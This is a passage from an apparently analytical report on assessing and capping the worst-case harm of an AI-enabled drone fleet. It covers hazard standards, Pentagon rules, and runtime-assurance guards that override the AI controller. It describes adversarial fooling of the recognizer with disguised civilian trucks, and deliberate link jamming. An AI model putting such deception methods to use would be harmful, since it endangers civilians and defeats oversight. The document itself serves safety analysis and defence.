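These categories suit some of the drone's hazards better than others. A crash in a village is easy to classify. But if an $80,000 drone comes down in enemy territory with its recognizer intact, the hazard counts as negligible because nobody is hurt and the loss is under $100,000, even though the enemy can now use it to practice fooling the other 49 drones. The catastrophic category covers both a strike that kills one person and a failure that sends 50 drones against civilians at once.

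A program office also has to name the tasks it wants in its contract. When a contract requires the standard but names no task, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to the summary on the EverySpec library's page for the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* (2012). An office that wants a separate early list of hazards, for example, has to order Task 201. The standard also gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which borrows from car-safety rules to fill the gap.

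### How much control the software has

Engineers can't easily put a failure rate on software, so the standard also rates how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five categories, and the search drone could fall into any of the first three, depending on its design:

- If it can fire on its own after losing its radio link, with nothing able to stop it in time, its software is in category 1, autonomous.
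- If it fires unless the operator vetoes the strike within ten seconds, it is in category 2, semi-autonomous.
- If it can't fire until the operator approves, and independent safeguards back up that approval, it is in category 3, redundant fault tolerant.

Because the drone can kill, categories 1 and 2 put its software at the highest criticality level. Analysts must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Category 3 puts it one level lower, where they don't have to analyze the code.

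For the drone, this top level is less demanding than it sounds, because reading code reveals little about a learned recognizer, whose behavior depends on millions of parameters. Category 3 also assumes that the operator really checks the drone's identification. If the screen shows a truck inside a red box labeled "launcher", many operators will accept the label. A human-factors specialist could measure this by adding pictures of ordinary trucks labeled "launcher" to a training exercise. If operators approve most of them, the group should rate the drone as though nobody were checking.

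### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

Lists of hazards tend to consist mostly of parts that could break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999, when its software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

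The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes a method with four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they check each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe, and finally they work out why each of these might happen.

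| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the search drone | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A bus parks beside the launcher after the operator approves the strike, and nobody cancels | The operator watches until impact |
| Someone gives it at the wrong moment or place | An operator approves a strike on a launcher that another drone has already hit, as rescuers arrive | Operators see recent strikes before approving |
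| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A slow radio link delivers the approval 40 seconds late | Approvals expire after five seconds |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Permission to search an area stays active after refugees enter it | Permission expires unless a commander renews it |

In the slow-link case, the recognizer correctly identified a launcher, the operator correctly approved the strike and the radio delivered the message intact. But a vehicle moving at 36 kilometers an hour covers 400 meters in 40 seconds, so a munition aimed at the approved position would hit whatever is there by then. A list of broken parts would not include this accident, because no part broke.

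The same table helps with attacks, since an enemy could cause that delay on purpose by jamming the link just enough to slow it down. Leveson and William Young extended the method to security for this reason. The method doesn't rank what it finds, so a group might end up with 200 unsafe commands in no order, and another group that drew the diagram differently would get a different list. It makes sense to use STPA to find hazards and MIL-STD-882E to rank the accidental ones.

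### A strike on civilians, by accident and by design

The most serious hazard on the drone's list is a strike on civilians. Suppose the commander has chosen the higher threshold, so the recognizer misreports one civilian vehicle in 5,000. A drone that passes 100 civilian vehicles per sortie then makes a false report on one sortie in 50. If operators wrongly approve one false report in 100, a drone hits civilians on one sortie in 5,000.

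The severity is catastrophic, and the probability level depends on whether the chance is measured per sortie or over a drone's life. Per sortie, 1 in 5,000 counts as remote, and the risk is serious. Over the 100 sorties of one drone's life, the chance is about 2 percent, which counts as probable, and the risk is high. The lifetime figure is the right one to use, because the standard describes its levels in terms of the life of an item. It also describes them for a fleet, and across this fleet's 5,000 sorties the expected number of such strikes is one. A program office in a hurry will be tempted to use the per-sortie figure, because a less senior official can then sign off on the risk.

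Now suppose the enemy wants to cause a scandal, so it bolts four drainpipes to the back of each of 50 civilian trucks and sends one truck past each drone. The recognizer reports a launcher nearly every time. The picture also looks like a launcher to the operator, who approves one strike in ten. The chance of hitting civilians on a sortie rises to 1 in 10, 500 times the accidental rate, and the commander should expect five such strikes a day.

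The group might try to fold the attack into a single figure. If it guessed that the enemy uses the trick on 5 percent of days, the average chance per sortie would be

$$0.95 \times 0.0002 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0052,$$

or about 1 in 190. That figure is wrong every day, since it is 26 times too high when the enemy is idle and 19 times too low when the trucks are out. It also hides the worst days. If the 50 sorties were independent and each had the average chance, the fleet would hit civilians three or more times on about 0.2 percent of days. Because one trick works on all 50 drones at once, the true figure is about 4 percent.

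The 5 percent will change as the enemy adapts. An enemy that loses many launchers to the drones will send out more trucks, and if operators learn to recognize drainpipes, it will try something else. Accidents don't adapt to the defender. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E sets out the Pentagon's commitment to protecting people from accidental harm, and the standard's probability scale suits that purpose.

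For a deliberate attack, the group should record what the enemy would need, taken from the threat model, and how many people could die if the attack worked. It should then assume that the attack will succeed at some point and ask how much harm could follow, since a worst-case limit is meant to cap that harm. Insurers estimate the probability of terrorist attacks to price their policies, and a planner dividing a budget among many bases may need a rough probability for each. The drone's commander can't rely on such estimates in the same way, because insurers spread their mistakes over thousands of policies and the commander has one fleet and one enemy.

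### Pentagon rules on AI cyber risk

The Department of Defense has separate guidance for the security side of the assessment, the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts its ordinary cybersecurity process to AI. The guide is advisory but cites binding policy where it exists. It names seven roles for securing a model during development: data scientists or engineers; privacy officers; cybersecurity teams; project, data and system owners; AI developers; legal teams; and end users together with the people whose data the system uses. The list omits safety engineers and human-factors specialists, and its legal teams deal with contracts, data sharing and liability, so a program that staffed its whole risk assessment from it would have nobody responsible for the law of war.

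Under the guide, a weapon goes through the full authorization process, while the model inside it gets a lighter cybersecurity assessment that is added to the weapon's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, although the authorizing official can demand one. That official isn't responsible for how well the model performs, though performance figures should inform the decision. The drone could therefore receive a valid cybersecurity authorization even if its recognizer fails in snow. This division of labor is reasonable as long as someone else checks how the recognizer performs in snow.

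Some of this advice is becoming mandatory. Since September 2026, Pentagon organizations may use AI tools to develop proprietary software only if those tools meet the guide's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, such as the drone's check on target coordinates.

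Congress went further in the defense authorization act of December 2025. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, covering threats such as model tampering, theft and hidden instructions. It also required a report on current practices by August 31, 2026. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework that would bind contractors through purchasing rules and match protection to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems. The drone's small recognizer is not one of them, but stealing it could help an enemy blind 50 drones, so the requirement to match protection to harm will matter more for it than the priority given to capable systems.

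The Pentagon does not seem to have published either the policy or the framework. A July commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the mid-June deadline for a status report on the framework had passed. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs, including the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. But on July 13 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that certification program to review its burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

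The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, also gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A group assessing the drone should check for both documents before it starts, and date its report so readers know which rules it followed.

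### How assessments go wrong

An assessment held after the design is fixed can usually recommend only warnings and training. MIL-STD-882E ranks these below other remedies. It puts removing the hazard through design first, followed by reducing it through design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally procedures and training. Adding an expiry time to approvals takes an afternoon if the group discovers the 40-second delay before anyone writes the radio software. Once the contractor has delivered 50 drones, it would probably just add a paragraph to the manual telling operators to be careful.

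Invented probabilities are harder to spot because they look like the product of analysis. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost. The Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* offers a way to put a number on an AI system's overall risk, but that number is only as good as the estimates that go into it. The earlier formula for a run of failed attacks also works for accidents, and can be used to catch the worst guesses. To support the rating "improbable" from flight records alone, the drone fleet would need about 3 million sorties without a failure, or 600 lifetimes.

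Senior people can overrule experts who have good evidence. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. The NSCAI recommended policies that let individuals raise concerns about irresponsible AI development. It also recommended a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency, since part-time volunteers were doing that work outside the Pentagon. For the drone, a cheaper protection is to attach each expert's written dissent to the form that the senior official signs.

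Assessors also go wrong by counting copies of one model as separate protections. Suppose two drones must both report a launcher before an operator sees it. If each misreports 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles as a launcher, an assessor might multiply the two rates and get 1 in 25 million. But both drones run the same recognizer and look at the same vehicle. If the second drone repeats the first one's mistake eight times in ten, the real rate is 1 in 6,250, hardly better than with one drone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections. A second drone with a heat camera and a separately trained model would be a better check, though still not fully independent.

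### Whether mixed groups judge better

Most of the evidence for mixed groups comes from outside weapons and AI, and it favors them only under certain conditions. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts agreed on who would do best, but their ranking was a poor guide to who did. The paper recommends broadly defined groups, structured questions and feedback. This is a good reason not to let the most senior engineer settle the drone's ratings.

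People from several fields can meet and still not share what each of them knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 studies of groups in which each member held some facts that the others lacked, and members could find the right answer only by pooling them. These groups were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact. They spent most of their time on what everybody already knew. The operator who knows about the irrigation pipes may likewise never mention them.

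Speed is the main argument against large panels. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get defenses against drones into use faster, which told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo says lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and it bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo doesn't cover the search drone, but its reasoning could easily spread to systems like it. Reusing a review is sensible for an airframe that hasn't changed, but retraining a learned recognizer or moving it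 to new terrain should count as a material change.

A good assessment need not take long. Each of the six experts could spend a day alone writing down hazards and probabilities, with a reason for each. The group could then meet for two days, with the most junior member speaking first and the chair reading out any hazard that only one person had listed. After the discussion, the experts would revise their estimates in private, and the report would give the range and the middle value. If the operator puts the chance of wrongly approving a strike at 1 in 10 and the engineer puts it at 1 in 1,000, the program should test how often that error occurs before discussing anything else.

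## Setting the worst-case limit

Nobody can reliably estimate how often an enemy will fool the search drone, so the people assessing it have to work out its worst-case limit, which is the most harm the drone can do if its AI part behaves as badly as possible.

A worst-case limit must hold even if an enemy chooses every answer the recognizer gives. A limit of two munitions passes this test because the drone carries only two. "The drone attacks only launchers" fails because the enemy would decide what counts as a launcher. "The drone misreports one civilian vehicle in 5,000" also fails because that rate describes the recognizer under ordinary conditions. Limits that pass depend on physical quantities, such as fuel and explosive, or on permissions granted by something other than the AI.

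### What a designer can cap

| What to cap | Example on the search drone | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Two on board | The enemy may still choose where they land |
| Area | 20 square kilometers | The drone has to know where it is, and jamming can upset that |
| Time | The weapon works for 40 minutes after launch | A crowd can gather in less time than that |
| Speed | 72 kilometers an hour | Slow drones are easier to shoot down |
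| Target type | A munition that homes only on a working radar | The enemy can put a radar beside a clinic |
| Rate of action | One release every five minutes across the fleet | The fleet falls behind when many launchers appear at once |
| Reach into other systems | No drone can give orders to another | A bad software update still reaches all 50 |

Some of these caps depend on each other. A drone that flies at 72 kilometers an hour and has fuel for another half hour can travel 36 kilometers, which puts about 4,000 square kilometers within its reach. If only the drone's own software keeps it inside the search area, its worst-case area is 200 times as large as the search area on the commander's map.

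Target type is the hardest to limit, because most descriptions of a target depend on the recognizer. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A limit on time and area would still hold, whatever the lawyers decide about the tanks.

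### Damage potential

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task and the setting are, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to step in. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

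People easily underestimate how long an operator needs to intervene. Some weapons stop after each attack and wait for approval, so an operator can see the first mistake before allowing a second. Others keep attacking unless somebody intervenes. Scharre calls human supervision of a fast weapon an illusion of control, and compares the supervisor to a distracted driver expected to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in heavy highway traffic. Suppose a fault made all 50 search drones release both munitions within a minute. All 100 munitions would be released before an operator who saw the first explosion could find the stop button.

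Scharre also argues that planners should add up the damage that all identical weapons in use could do, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. For example, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers of all eight shut down.

A rough formula for the search drones follows from this. Let $M$ be the number of munitions in the fleet, $r$ the fastest rate at which it can release them, $T$ the time before a person can stop it, $a$ the number of releases that one approval allows, and $K$ the most people one munition can hit. The worst case is then

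$$H = \min(M,\; rT,\; a) \times K.$$

Only the smallest of the three terms matters. Halving the number of munitions does nothing if an approval already allows fewer releases than that.

The formula should not rely on the operator's judgment as Scharre's idea does. A human in the loop reduces damage potential only if that person has enough information to judge, and the drone's operators approved strikes on one in ten of the civilian trucks that the enemy had disguised with drainpipes. The limit should therefore give no credit for an operator's skill at spotting fakes, and should count an approval only as a moment when somebody looks at what the last strikes hit.

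### The drone in numbers

Each drone searches its own 20 square kilometers, where 50 people live per square kilometer, or about 1,000 in all. Each munition can hit everyone within 0.001 square kilometers, a circle about 18 meters in radius. If both munitions landed at random, the expected number of people hit would be

$$2 \times 50 \times 0.001 = 0.1,$$

or one person for every ten such failures.

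But people gather, and an enemy who wants a scandal can park a disguised truck in the middle of a gathering. If each munition hits 30 people, the drone hits 60, which is 600 times the random figure for the same drone over the same villages. The whole fleet of 50 drones has 100 munitions and could hit 3,000 people if the drones search separate areas. If they all searched the same area, they could hit at most its 1,000 residents and any visitors.

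Now suppose the munitions stay locked until a commander approves a batch, and each approval unlocks four releases across the fleet. Operators still look at every target. Even if the enemy fools every operator, the fleet can hit at most 4 × 30 = 120 people per approval.

Because the cap applies per approval, it works only if the next batch stays locked until someone has watched the video of the last one. Otherwise, a commander could approve 25 batches without looking at the results, which would allow all 100 releases and bring the worst case back to 3,000.

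The figure of 30 also needs justifying, because it reflects conditions in the villages, not a limit of the weapon. The lethal area of 0.001 square kilometers has room for 2,000 people standing two to a square meter. If 300 people crowd together at a weekly market, a single release could hit all of them, so even a limit of one release would not keep the worst case at 120. A commander who wants to stay within 120 therefore can't use the drone there on market day. Designers can also shrink the warhead. Halving the lethal radius cuts the lethal area to a quarter, though a smaller warhead may not destroy a launcher.

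### What the cap costs

The cap is only a small burden on an ordinary day. With the higher reporting threshold, the fleet reports three or four launchers and one civilian vehicle a day, so one or two approvals cover all the reports.

The cost comes on the worst days of a war. Suppose the enemy sends out 40 launchers at once, and the fleet finds 28 of them. The launchers drive away after half an hour, and a commander needs ten minutes to review each batch before approving the next. That leaves time for three batches, at 0, 10 and 20 minutes. If every munition destroys its target, the results look like this:

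| Releases per approval | Most people hit before a review | Launchers destroyed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 120 | 12 |
| 8 | 240 | 24 |
| No cap | 3,000 | 28 |

A cap of eight looks like the best choice here, because it doubles the number of launchers destroyed and keeps the worst case far below 3,000. Adding a second commander with a separate batch of four would destroy as many launchers and have the same worst case, because the enemy could fool both commanders at once. Faster review would help more. If commanders could check a batch in five minutes, they would also destroy 24 launchers under a cap of four, with a worst case of 120.

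The 3,000 shows how much the commander is trusting to the recognizer, the operators and luck. It isn't a forecast, and a skeptical officer could fairly say that no enemy could lead 100 munitions to 100 separate crowds. The officer might also object that the armed forces don't treat other weapons this way, since a bomber crew could hit far more people than the drones and nobody stops it after four bombs. But 50 crews rarely make the same mistake in the same minute, and each can call off an attack on seeing a market below. Crews who share the same bad intelligence come closer to the drones' problem, and a cap might help with them too.

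Military leaders still have to decide what worst case they will accept. An engineer can calculate that four releases put up to 120 people at risk, but not whether destroying a dozen launchers is worth that risk. The cap also depends on location. Over open sea with no civilian ships, $K$ is close to zero for civilians, so the cap could be much looser, although friendly ships would still need protection.

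### When one weapon is already too many

A cap on munitions doesn't help with nuclear weapons, because a single accidental explosion would be a catastrophe. The Pentagon instead limits the probability of an accident, and this is probably the oldest numerical limit of its kind. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic matters, set two criteria that are still cited today. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's whole life in storage and handling. In abnormal conditions, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, it must not exceed one in a million. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* quotes both figures from Philipp Bleek, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute.

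The criteria are strict even for a large arsenal. Four thousand weapons in normal conditions would together have about a four-in-a-million chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, and 30 serious accidents would together have a chance of about 1 in 33,000. The criteria cover only such detonations. They don't cover a leader ordering a launch because of a false warning, or an accident in which only a bomb's ordinary explosives go off and scatter plutonium, as happened near Palomares in Spain in 1966.

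Walske's memo did not say how to meet the criteria. Weapon designers eventually met them with physical barriers that keep electrical power away from the detonators. If each of two barriers fails in one accident in 1,000, and nothing makes them fail together, both fail in one accident in a million. Showing this directly by burning a million bombs would have been impractical.

The drone's recognizer can't meet such a criterion because an enemy, unlike a fire, studies the weapon. A probability limit does suit the lock that enforces the cap on releases, at least against accidents. If the lock failed on one sortie in a million, the fleet would have a 1 in 200 chance of a failure over its 5,000 sorties. The program could then state its limit in two parts, 120 people per approval and a one-in-a-million chance per sortie that the lock fails. That is more informative than the Pentagon's usual severity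 categories, which group one death with 3,000.

### What Pentagon rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, sets no numerical worst-case limit. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must break off or get more input from the operator. A search drone limited to 40 minutes and 20 square kilometers would comply, but so might one limited to two days and 2,000 square kilometers, if a commander intended that.

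The directive calls on designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly rules out cutting risk to the minimum by never attacking. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the revision added clarifications and a flowchart but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

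The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only time and not area, but it was stricter than the 2023 version about lost contact. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its radio link, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorized operator had already chosen. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure.

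Part of the old rule still applies through the definitions. A drone that picked its own targets after losing contact would count as an autonomous weapon, and most offensive weapons of that kind need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The drone's program should therefore write its own rule, for example that the munitions lock after ten seconds without contact. An enemy with a good jammer could then disarm the fleet. A program that finds this risk unacceptable should say so openly and recalculate its worst case for a drone that nobody can call back.

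The rules are also about to change. In June the White House ordered an update by early September, to be followed by a review every year, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep pace with new technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

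The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

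If that future arrives, a cap of four releases per approval will not work, because there will be no approvals. A limit on the rate of release would have to replace it. If the fleet could release one munition every five minutes and a supervisor needed 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the fleet would release three munitions and could hit 90 people. That is a tighter limit than the 120, provided the supervisor can stop the drones within 15 minutes.

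### No use at all

The strictest limit is to keep the AI out of the weapon altogether. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed this limit. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

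The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET.

The White House sided with the Pentagon in its June memorandum, without naming Anthropic. National security agencies must now ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the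 termination rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should control the limit on them. If the Pentagon didn't want weapons that act alone, a contract forbidding them would not have constrained it that year. It worried about the next contract, and about a supplier withdrawing a system in the middle of a war. That worry is reasonable, because a switch controlled by a company is one more thing that can fail or be hacked, and soldiers who depend on a system need to know who can turn it off.

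Anthropic also had reason to want more than an assurance. Two months later, the Pentagon approved a doctrine under which the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A policy can change without any change to the weapon. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. If only a procedure keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous, the worst case should be estimated as if someone will drop the procedure.

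A company's refusal meets the test for a limit because it holds however badly the model behaves. But it limits only that company's model, and the Pentagon has other suppliers. Amodei's argument also depends on reliability, which could improve. Anyone who doubts that reliability can ever be proved against a clever enemy would want a cap on harm even after the models improved, and might accept an unreliable model in a weapon that could do little damage. Scharre thought autonomous weapons could already be lawful in limited cases, such as attacks on military vehicles or underwater operations where no civilians are present.

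Banning the search drone would cut the worst case from 120 people per approval to zero, but it would also leave the three or four launchers that the fleet finds each day free to fire. The ban is the better choice if engineers can't make the cap hold, or if the commander finds even 120 too many. Otherwise the cap is better, because it provides most of the protection while giving up much less of the drone's military value.

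### When the software only advises

Targeting software often controls no weapon whose effects could be capped. It searches images and reports and suggests targets, and people decide whether to strike them. The drone's recognizer could do the same job from a server at headquarters. Directive 3000.09 covers the recognizer aboard the drone, because it applies to weapons that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. It may not cover the recognizer on the server, because the directive exempts systems that aren't weapon systems.

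CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under review, but it would not by itself limit the worst-case harm, because that still depends on how many of the software's suggestions people accept.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows the difficulty. These facts are not in serious dispute. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

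AI's role in the strike is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can say whether the software suggested the school as a target, whether a person would have chosen it anyway,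 or whether anyone checked.

Even a complete investigation might not produce a number for the software's share. Four people might check each target, but if all four looked at the same old photograph, in which the school was still part of the base, they would probably all miss the error. Whoever sets the limit can't treat those four checks as independent, and the same is true of two drones that run the same recognizer.

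A headquarters can cap the number of targets it acts on each day. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each target gets through 16 in an eight-hour shift, so checking 1,000 targets in a day takes 63 reviewers. With 20 reviewers, the headquarters could refuse to strike more than 320 new targets a day, however many the software suggested. The cap slows strikes, though speed is the main reason for buying such software, and commanders in the first days of a war will want to lift it.

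A limit on the number of strikes doesn't limit the harm from each one, which depends on who is in the building. A commander could forbid strikes within 200 meters of any listed school unless a reviewer had seen a picture taken in the past 24 hours. That rule doesn't depend on the software's judgment, but it doesn't protect schools missing from the list.

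## Building the limit into vehicles and weapons

A cap of four releases per approval protects people only if some part of the drone enforces it even when the AI misbehaves. That part, the guard, is a simpler component that engineers check separately and that can block or override the AI. In the usual arrangement, called runtime assurance, the guard monitors a complex controller during operation and switches to a safe backup when the system nears a boundary. A guard of this kind has saved the lives of some Air Force pilots. But guards also fail, and two protections that look independent can fail together.

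### A simple program behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the basic design, called Simplex, in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more trustworthy one. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

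Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but give it no way to add, change or delete any. A checker then reads the result once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, however badly the fast program performs.

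Flight commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a particular turn is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check instead whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the turn. If it could, the command goes through, even if it was a poor choice. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal controller is complex and new, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal one should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

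On the search drone, a Simplex guard for the edge of the search area would work like this:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 meters per second.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would put the drone a tenth of a second later, and whether the drone could still stop inside the area from there.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command to the motors unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the switch ignores the AI and connects a trusted backup, which brakes until the drone hovers.
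5. The switch reconnects the AI when a set condition holds, for example once the drone has stopped and the AI proposes a course away from the edge.

Without the last condition, the drone might flip between the AI and the backup many times a second.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an introduction by an Air Force researcher and university engineers, explains that engineers have to verify the monitor, switch and backup, but don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes. The drone's contractor could therefore retrain the recognizer every month on newly painted trucks without checking the fence again. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system but can't replace all confidence in the main controller. If the AI tried to leave the area every minute, the fence would prevent harm, but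 the drone would find few launchers.

### Where the guard has to act

A drone can be inside its area and already be certain to leave it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit it yet but can't avoid it. The guard therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed.

The search drone flies at up to 20 meters per second and can brake at 4 meters per second squared. If $v$ is its speed, $a$ its braking and $\tau$ the delay before the brakes take effect, the distance it needs is

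$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A drone flying at 20 meters per second and braking at 4 meters per second squared needs $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ meters to stop. If the sensors, computer and motors need half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 meters first, so the guard must act 60 meters from the edge. At half the speed, the total distance is only 17.5 meters.

This has little effect on the search. If the search area is a square, about 5 percent of it lies within 60 meters of the edge, and the drone can still search that strip by flying more slowly.

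The 60-meter figure depends on the assumed braking. If a gust or a weak motor cuts the braking to 3 meters per second squared, the drone needs almost 77 meters to stop. A guard that acts at 60 meters would then let it cross the edge at 10 meters per second and stop about 17 meters outside. An error in the drone's estimated position can also make the guard act too late. Designers add a buffer to allow for these problems, and a guard that acted at 90 meters would cover both the weaker braking and a position error of 13 meters.

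### Barrier functions

Braking hard at a fixed line is crude, especially with a person on board. A newer kind of guard changes the command gradually as the system nears the boundary. It uses a barrier function, whose value $h$ measures how much room the system has left. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a widely used form of the method, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

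For the drone, leaving out the delay to keep the formula short, the room left is the distance to the edge minus the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The guard allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The room left, $h$, may shrink each second by no more than a set fraction $\alpha$ of what remains. When $h$ is large, this barely restricts the drone. The allowed shrinkage falls to zero as $h$ does, so a drone that starts with room to spare never runs out.

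For a drone flying straight at the edge with acceleration $u$, the rule works out as $u \le a(\alpha h/v - 1)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 per second, it gives these limits at 20 meters per second:

| Distance to the edge | Room left | What the guard requires |
|---|---|---|
| 150 meters | 100 meters | Nothing |
| 100 meters | 50 meters | No speeding up |
| 75 meters | 25 meters | Braking at half strength or more |
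| 50 meters | 0 | Full braking |

In practice the drone would already have slowed down by the time it reached 75 meters, so the last two rows would matter only after something like a strong gust. The guard picks the permitted command closest to the AI's command. A computer finds it by solving a small optimization problem again at every moment. This lets the AI keep steering along the edge while the guard controls only the approach to it.

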